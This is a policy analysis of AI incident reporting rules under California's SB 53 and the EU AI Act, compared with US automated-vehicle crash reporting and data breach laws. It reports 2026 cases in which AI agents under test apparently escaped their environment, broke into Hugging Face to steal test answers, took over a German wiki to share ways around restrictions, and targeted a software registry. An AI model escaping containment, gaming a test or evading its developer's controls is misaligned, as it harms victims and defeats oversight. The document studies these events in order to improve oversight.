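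In California, the Office of Emergency Services cannot write safety rules. SB 53 lets it adopt regulations only to recognise a federal reporting standard as equivalent to the state's. Once it recognises one, developers can choose to follow the federal standard instead. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. No agency is responsible for pointing out whether the existing incident categories miss important events.

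A comparison by Gomez and colleagues found that neither the EU nor California requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Ten small failures with the same cause could therefore go unreported, even if together they pointed to a serious fault. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison and finds the same gaps in its twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU but not the United States. In most of them, reporting duties come from older laws and fall on the businesses that use AI, seldom on the companies that build the models.

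### Three invented events

The following examples show how differently these laws work. In each example, the developer is large enough for SB 53 to cover it, sells its models in the EU and has signed the Code, and the EU's high-risk rules already apply.

In the first example, an ambulance service in France uses a dispatch system that another company built on the developer's model. The system sends an ambulance to the wrong address and a patient dies. Dispatching ambulances is a high-risk use, so the company that sells the system must report to the French authority within 10 days. If the model contributed to the error, its developer must also report to the AI Office within 10 days under the Code. In California, SB 53 would probably not require a report. One death is far below the threshold of 50, nobody stole the model's weights, and sending an ambulance to the wrong address is an ordinary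 mistake rather than an obvious loss of control. But SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so someone could argue that the error counts as one.

Suppose that criminals copy the weights of the developer's best model and nobody is injured. Under the Code, the developer must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. A company that had not signed the Code would have a weaker obligation, because it could argue that a theft is not a malfunction of an AI system and has not yet caused any of the harms in Article 3(49). Article 73 would not apply, since no high-risk system has failed. California would require a report only after someone used the stolen model to kill or injure people, when a warning would be much less useful.

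In the last example, the developer is testing an unreleased model's programming skill on computers that are supposed to be isolated from the internet. The model, running as an agent, gets out of this test environment and copies files from another company's server before an engineer stops it, but nobody is injured.

Under SB 53 this incident is not a reportable loss of control, because nobody was injured. It could still count as deception if the agent disguised its activity to get past the developer's monitoring. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this was a test of programming. But if the agent used a connection that an engineer had left open and hid nothing, SB 53 would not require a report, even though the agent had reached the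 same server and taken the same files.

Article 73 would not apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 is harder to apply. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have five days to report under the Code. But the developer could cite the Act's exclusion for testing before release, and the AI Office could answer that an agent operating on another company's server is no longer confined to a test. The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question. Maarten Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the Act did require a report of that incident.

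## What happened when AI incidents first tested these laws?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach was the first prominent test of the new reporting laws. California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act had applied for almost a year, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for violating it until 2 August.

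The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This was probably the weekend of 11 and 12 July, although Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and told the police. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

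The first public account therefore came from the victim, which had no duty to report under any of the AI laws. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the European industry association DIGITAL SME, notes that almost everything else outsiders knew came from the company responsible.

### Did California's law require a report?

Because the breach injured nobody, only SB 53's deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide this category into three elements, all of which a reportable incident must satisfy, and test the breach against each. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the analysis would also apply to their laws.

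The first element requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but getting past restrictions does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and Arnold and Llerena note that public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they did.

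The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation, with the filters that normally block high-risk hacking turned off, to see how well the agents could attack targets in a closed environment. But as far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

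The last element is the hardest to satisfy, because the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking raises the potential consequences of what an agent does, but say most improvements in AI do the same. They consider a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

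There is also a reasonable argument that the risk had materially increased. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and these agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face without any instruction to do so. The breach fell short of a catastrophe only in scale, and the damage may have been small mainly because of which company the agents attacked.

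Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. California officials also said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The officials' view comes from the government that would have to enforce the law, though it is not a court ruling.

If the officials are right, SB 53 did not cover one of the most serious AI incidents then known. The law also requires a developer to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether it must file a report. Either judgment may require an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce the information needed for these judgments. In this case, determining whether the agents had hidden their activity depended largely on OpenAI's own records.

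Even a mandatory report might have told the state little. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including some questions from Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*:

- how difficult the test environment was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how OpenAI detected the breach, and how long that took
- whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before

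A company could give every detail that SB 53 requires without answering any of these questions. The question about earlier incidents proved important because outside researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and targeted a software registry in May.

Two committees of the California Assembly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said the hearing was already on the calendar when stories about the breach appeared (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, spoke of a "loss in control" over the summer, but SB 53 did not treat it as reportable because nobody was hurt.

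Kyla Guru, who testified for Anthropic, said OpenAI's discovery had prompted her company to review its own past tests, where it found three similar break-ins. Anthropic could learn from the breach because OpenAI had made it public. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report, SB 53 would not have required the state to warn other developers.

### What did European authorities receive?

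On 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

OpenAI must therefore have given its first notice by 21 July. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it had five days to notify the Commission of a serious cybersecurity breach. It met that deadline if it did not know that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

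A private briefing may not count as a formal report. The clearest evidence that OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face breach is Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office, and contrasted this with a later case in which a Commission spokesperson confirmed that no formal report had arrived. OpenAI's report is not public, so outsiders can't judge how complete it was.

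The law may not have required OpenAI to report. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The next case could differ partly because Article 55 applies to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, which DIGITAL SME cites as the reason OpenAI had reporting duties. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. If the agents had run on that model alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

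A breach involving only unreleased models is quite likely. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than public ones most of the time, and warn that the internal models may run with fewer safeguards. The reporting duty would then be least certain for the models that most need monitoring.

The Act excludes testing before release, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the law treats a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should update the Act to cover models still in testing. In October, Stegmüller relayed a Euronews report that experts doubted whether the Act applied to the hacks, while a Commission official said it could.

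If the Act did apply, European officials received a mandatory report of a Californian company's breach, which California's own law probably did not require the company to report. Arnold and Llerena note that the Commission may share such information with countries outside the EU if they sign confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore, in principle, learn from the Commission what their own laws did not require OpenAI to tell them.

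### The incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) says the agents swapped answers to test questions and shared ways around the limits on them. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events.

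It is unclear whether any deadline applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so the incident did not clearly fall into any category in the Code. It may fit California's deception category better than the Hugging Face breach does, because agents that teach one another to evade restrictions are plausibly subverting their developer's controls. But that category also requires the incident to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to argue for the takeover of an abandoned wiki.

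News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September a journalist asked about it and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "We have indeed received an incident report." In *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Reuters took him to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. His reply fits either account because it does not specify which incident the report described. He also did not say when the report arrived, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether OpenAI had reported "without undue delay".

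The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm the more serious claim. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

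| OpenAI incident in 2026 | Who first made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers, September | Yes according to Reuters, no according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, September | None by 18 September |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, according to Euractiv |

News accounts dispute two of the three reports, and the third concerns an attack that the victim had detected itself. The reports are therefore weak evidence that the duty to report brings hidden incidents to light. Companies are not necessarily concealing incidents, because they cannot report what they haven't noticed, and The Next Web says no existing monitoring caught the agents on the wiki.

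### The Commission starts asking questions

By 9 October the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The requests covered possible copyright infringement as well as safety.

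According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the earlier requests concerned how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The AI Office did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them.

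Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She explained that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

In November, the AI Office was probably still exchanging questions and answers with both companies rather than formally investigating them. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the office was investigating both. But Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and described an investigation as a possible next step. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation even after a company reports a serious incident. Developers also do not have to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

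### Did the incidents produce regulation?

Supporters of evidence-triggered regulation can fairly say that officials and companies responded within months. OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 and asked California to strengthen it. Newsom issued an executive order in September, and recommendations followed in November. OpenAI also announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed more cases of its models taking unexpected actions. It seems unlikely that all of this would have happened in the same few months without the breach.

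But none of these steps sets binding rules for how developers test their agents. A governor cannot amend a statute by executive order, so widening the definition of a critical safety incident still requires the legislature. Recommendations are not binding, and a company can change its own reporting framework at any time. Companies must answer the Commission's questions, but they don't have to change how they test their models.

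The reporting laws also seem to have contributed little to the response in California. The state had apparently received no mandatory report about the breach, and legislators could read about it in the newspapers. OpenAI's public statement came sooner than the law would probably have required. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident and OpenAI had discovered its role on 16 July, when Hugging Face made its announcement, it would have had 15 days, until 31 July, to report it. GovAI similarly finds that the public learned about recent incidents from AI companies, the businesses their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators.

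Europe's mandatory channel did better, since the Commission heard about the breach before OpenAI's public statement and before the AI Office could impose fines. The duty to report may have encouraged that, but OpenAI had good reasons to brief regulators anyway, because Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and had already gone to the police. An incident that no victim notices would test the law better. The wiki and RubyGems cases are closer to that, and they provide much less evidence that the duty works.

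When regulators rely on public disclosure, a developer might reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing about an incident. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Virkkunen said she knew of incidents at other companies, but the specific questions she described in November went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both publicly admitted theirs.

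The events of 2026 are also a poor example of basing rules on incident data. Officials responded to a few dramatic cases without knowing how many others had occurred or how many tests had ended safely. A single case can expose a gap in a law, as the Hugging Face breach did in California, but it can't show whether agents are escaping more often or which precautions prevent escapes. Nearly four months after the breach, the Commission was still asking two of the largest developers how many incidents they had experienced.

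## What did mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles lead to?

America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has received regular reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, when it ordered more than 100 companies to send them. The European Commission, by contrast, had to ask AI companies how many incidents they had experienced. The crash reports have helped NHTSA open investigations and have contributed to some recalls. By early December 2026, however, there still seemed to be no binding federal rule on how well an automated vehicle must drive.

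### What companies must report

Mandatory crash reporting began with NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Federal law already allowed the agency to order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", so it did not have to write a regulation first. It served the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then, NHTSA had few sources of prompt crash reports, and they varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

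The order covers two technologies, "Level 2" driver assistance and automated driving systems. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, the Full Self-Driving system that Tesla sells to car owners. Automated driving systems perform the whole task of driving, at least in certain places or conditions. The robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, use such a system.

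NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current requirements. A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The company has five days to report if any of these things happened:

- somebody died
- somebody went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
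- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing (for automated driving systems only)

Companies must also report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. The damage must normally exceed $1,000 for a crash to be reportable, but a smaller amount is enough if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies do not have to report driver assistance crashes that cause only minor damage.

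These triggers leave much less to the company's judgement than California's SB 53. An AI developer must decide whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk, while a carmaker must determine something simpler, such as whether an airbag deployed. The five days start when the carmaker hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the duty, explains that the agency wanted a broad and objective definition of a crash to limit subjective decisions by companies. The penalties are also larger than California's. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, while SB 53 has a limit of $1 million.

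The deadlines were originally tighter. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes a duty to report some crashes within one day and send an update after ten. An amendment that took effect in May 2023 adopted several changes the industry had sought and formalised existing practice. The 2025 amendment went further, as the table shows.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
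|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | One day in some cases, with scheduled updates | Five days, with updates only when there is new information |
| Minor automated driving crashes | Any property damage | More than $1,000 of damage, with exceptions |
| Driver assistance crashes in which the only trigger is a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Months without a reportable crash | Company files a report anyway | No report |
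| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports the crash | Usually only one reports |

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes earlier speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order. Instead, NHTSA kept the order's basic structure and removed paperwork it considered unnecessary. Some of the changes could improve the data, since duplicate reports make crashes hard to count. But because of the changes, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the vehicles had become safer.

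### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial reports a year, 5,425 on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance. The agency made these forecasts to estimate paperwork, but it says the driver assistance figure is consistent with what it has received under the new requirements.

Automated driving produces more crash reports than driver assistance, even though driver assistance is installed in millions of cars and robotaxis are still few. This is partly because companies must report minor crashes only for automated driving. Among the serious crashes that companies must report within five days, NHTSA expects more from driver assistance (3,704) than from automated driving (2,810).

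Companies also differ in how many of their vehicles' crashes they learn about. A robotaxi has many sensors and a company that monitors it. A car with driver assistance usually belongs to a private owner, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically can therefore report more crashes than a competitor because it knows about more of them. Even these automatic systems miss many crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record.

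The reports also lack exposure data, because companies do not have to say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. If one company reported 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another reported 10 in one million, the second would have crashed five times as often per mile despite reporting fewer crashes. Even these rates could mislead if one company drove mainly on quiet suburban roads and the other in a crowded city centre.

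NHTSA refused in 2026 to add mileage to the reports. It regards the reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. It also refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Both refusals make sense for an agency looking for individual faults, but they make the reports much less useful for deciding whether automated vehicles need stricter rules.

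Waymo can compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers because it knows its own mileage. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars with no human at the wheel. They divided the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA by those miles. For human drivers, they used police crash records and traffic estimates from the same cities, limited to similar types of road, and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove most. They also matched crashes by severity, because Waymo must report small dents that a human driver would probably never mention to the police, and comparing all reported crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. They found, for example, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

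Waymo has an interest in this result, and outsiders cannot repeat the study for a company that keeps its mileage secret. The study also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would involve fewer than one death. A low average crash rate can also hide a particular fault, and several of Waymo's faults became known through incidents that never entered its crash statistics.

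### Investigations

NHTSA says driver assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations. It makes this claim in a document that justifies keeping the reporting duty, but at least one important case supports it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, covering about 2.4 million cars, after it found four reports under the order of cars that crashed with the system in use after entering an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A local police force that dealt with one of these crashes would have had little reason to suspect a pattern. NHTSA could see one because it had reports from the whole country in the same format, with the name of the manufacturer and the system involved.

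The reports can also expose problems with reporting itself. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many of its crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency could notice the delay because it had the dates of both the crashes and the reports.

Other investigations began without these reports. NHTSA started investigating Autopilot in August 2021, less than two months after it issued the order, because Teslas had since 2018 repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. Reports under the order did not reveal this problem, though they could add later cases to the investigation.

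### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports omitted the dragging. The dragging was the most important fact for a regulator, because another driver was largely at fault for the first impact, while Cruise's software made the car move again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

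The order gave NHTSA grounds to punish the omission. Cruise agreed in a September 2024 consent order to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision of its reporting. In an agreement with federal prosecutors that November, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

The two payments were small for General Motors. Losing the right to operate in California hurt Cruise far more, and the state imposed that sanction. The case also shows how hard it can be to detect an incomplete report. In this case there was an injured woman, a police response and video of the whole event. But if an AI agent's developer held the only logs, an authority might have no way of knowing what the developer had left out.

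### The dispute over redacted narratives

NHTSA publishes crash reports every month, which California does not do with reports from AI developers. But a company may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written description of the crash. A reader would look to the narrative to learn that a car had stopped and then moved again. In 2025, Tesla withheld the narratives for crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, while Waymo generally published its own.

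Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objects to this practice. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) supports renewing the order but argues that narratives help researchers and the public understand how crashes occur. NHTSA answers that federal law prohibits it from releasing confidential business information. Companies are supposed to mark only the specific words they want to protect and to justify the request. The agency withholds the text until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim.

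NHTSA can still investigate when a crash report is redacted, because its staff can read the full version. Everyone else sees only the redacted one, including competitors whose vehicles might have the same fault. Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but a robotaxi company that sees only the month, road type and damage about a rival's crash has much less reason to check its own software.

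### Recalls

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA had investigated Autopilot for more than two years. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings to keep drivers attentive. By April 2024, NHTSA had opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued.

Waymo's recalls show more clearly which faults crash reports can reveal. In May 2025, the company recalled about 1,200 vehicles whose software sometimes failed to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating low-speed collisions with such objects for a year. The order is well suited to revealing this fault because companies must report a robotaxi's collision with a gate even if the damage is slight.

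By contrast, the order did not require Waymo to report when its cars illegally passed school buses, even though each violation could have killed a child. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. School officials in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road, and officials in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after these problems became public, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The order covers crashes, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

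The recall did not end the problem either. Waymo said it had finished installing the new software by 17 November 2025, but a year later, most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after that date. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo's cars also drove into construction zones on freeways. California barred them from its freeways in November 2026, and Waymo filed a recall although it knew of no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). On the same day, Waymo filed another recall after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic.

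| Problem | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Four crash reports under the order | Investigation in 2024 |
| Tesla's Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles | Crashes that began before the order | Investigation in 2021, recall in 2023 |
| Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian | Video; Cruise's first reports omitted it | Suspension, recall and fines |
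| Waymo cars hitting gates and chains | Minor collisions, which the order covers | Investigation in 2024, recall in 2025 |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | School officials and news reports | Recall in 2025, new inquiry in 2026 |
| Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes | Incidents without collisions | Freeway ban and recall in 2026 |

Only the first case clearly started with the order, and it is an investigation rather than a recall. The order probably contributed more than the table shows, since a company that must report every crash has a reason to fix a fault before NHTSA asks about it. The order also gives investigators more cases to examine once they suspect a problem. Still, NHTSA would probably have taken longer to notice the school bus and freeway cases if it had relied on crash reports alone. Robotaxis drive in public, where teachers, police officers and passengers can film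 them, but few people outside an AI company can watch its agents this way.

### No general rule

Each of these recalls applied to only one company's vehicles, so none required a competitor's cars to stop for school buses. Federal safety standards regulate parts of an automated vehicle, such as its brakes and lights, but they do not include a test of how well it drives.

In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said officials aimed to finish requirements for automated vehicles' behaviour before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would first identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and then devise tests for them. OMB, the White House budget office, lists the project at the "prerule" stage, with an advance notice due in October 2026.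 An advance notice is only a request for comments, and a formal proposal and a final rule would have to follow. NHTSA does not appear to have published the notice by early December. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a summary from 19 November, mentions a December workshop on automated driving but not the notice.

The agency has moved faster on rules that would remove requirements.

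| Subject | Latest known stage | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Driving performance | Advance notice due October 2026, apparently not published | Set required behaviours and tests |
| Crash reporting | Still planned in May 2026 | Make the order a permanent regulation |
| Brake pedals | Proposed in June 2026 | Drop the requirement for vehicles that no human will drive |
| Lighting | Proposed in October 2026 | Drop some manual controls and standardise optional marker lamps |

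The lighting proposal would standardise the colour and brightness of lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself, but manufacturers could choose not to fit them, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. Even the reporting duty is still temporary. NHTSA announced a proposal for a permanent rule while the 2023 version of the order was in force, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026, the agency was still only planning one. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it again or adopts a permanent rule.

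NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and a recall can fix a defect much faster than a rule can, so the lack of a performance rule does not necessarily mean the order failed. Someone who trusts Waymo's safety figures could also argue that a rule based on today's technology would do more harm than good. Even a final rule can be delayed. NHTSA has a binding standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, but in November 2026 it proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

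It is also unclear how much the crash reports have influenced the planned performance rule. OMB's entry does not mention them. It justifies the project by citing the lack of a uniform way to assess automated vehicles and the "patchwork" of state laws, and classifies it as deregulatory. Claims Journal links the project to a series of mishaps, but its main examples are the incidents with construction zones and school buses, which involved few or no collisions. If NHTSA writes a rule requiring automated vehicles to stop for school buses, much of the evidence will have come from school districts that were not required to report incidents.

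## What did data breach and cyber incident notification laws lead to?

Unlike a robotaxi's mistakes, the theft of a company's customer records is often invisible to outsiders, and sometimes to the company itself. American states have required companies to disclose such thefts since 2003, and later laws in Europe and the United States also require reports to regulators and investors.

The laws may have reduced identity theft a little. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated a reduction of about 6%, but later studies disagree. The reports have seldom led to rules on how companies must protect their systems. Most of those rules either arrived with a reporting duty or followed a single prominent attack.

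### How the duty spread

California passed the first state breach notification law, SB 1386, in 2002. It requires companies and state agencies to tell people when someone obtains certain personal information about them, such as a name with a social security number. Earlier that year, hackers had broken into a payroll database with the details of about 265,000 state employees, including the legislators. Romanosky and colleagues quote Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, as crediting its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents.

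Few people outside California had reason to notice California's notification law until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal information, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their data. No other state required such letters. After officials elsewhere protested, ChoicePoint wrote to people in the rest of the country too, bringing the total to 163,000.

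Eight more states had laws in force by the end of 2005, and 19 joined them in 2006. By 2018 all fifty states had passed one, according to Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

Legislatures do not seem to have passed breach notification laws in response to measured harm. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not pass their laws faster or earlier. They tested this to show that their comparison between states was fair, but the result also suggests that legislators were copying one another after a scandal. However, identity theft figures are a crude measure of breaches because they include cases where the information was stolen from a wallet or letterbox.

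### Letters to victims and reports to regulators

Breach victims need to know which data the thieves took and how to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports so that nobody can open accounts in their names. A regulator looking for patterns needs every company to report the cause, the attackers' method, the protections in place and the date of discovery in the same form. Sending the same letter to ten thousand victims adds none of this information. California did not require companies to send its attorney general copies of notices about large breaches until 2012.

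Later laws were designed more to inform authorities and markets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data. NIS2, an EU directive that member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers essential services such as energy and health care. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would require reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but companies do not have to comply until a detailed rule is in effect.

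| Law | Who must hear | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Affected people; in some states also a regulator or credit agencies | Someone obtains specified personal information | Often "without unreasonable delay"; where states set a limit, mostly 45 to 90 days |
| GDPR | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk to them is high | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours for the authority |
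| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority or response team | A significant incident at a covered service | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| SEC rule | Investors, through a public filing | An incident the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | CISA | A substantial incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |

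These duties overlap but differ. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that a defence contractor with CIRCIA duties may also have to report to the Department of War within 72 hours and, if it is publicly listed, to the SEC.

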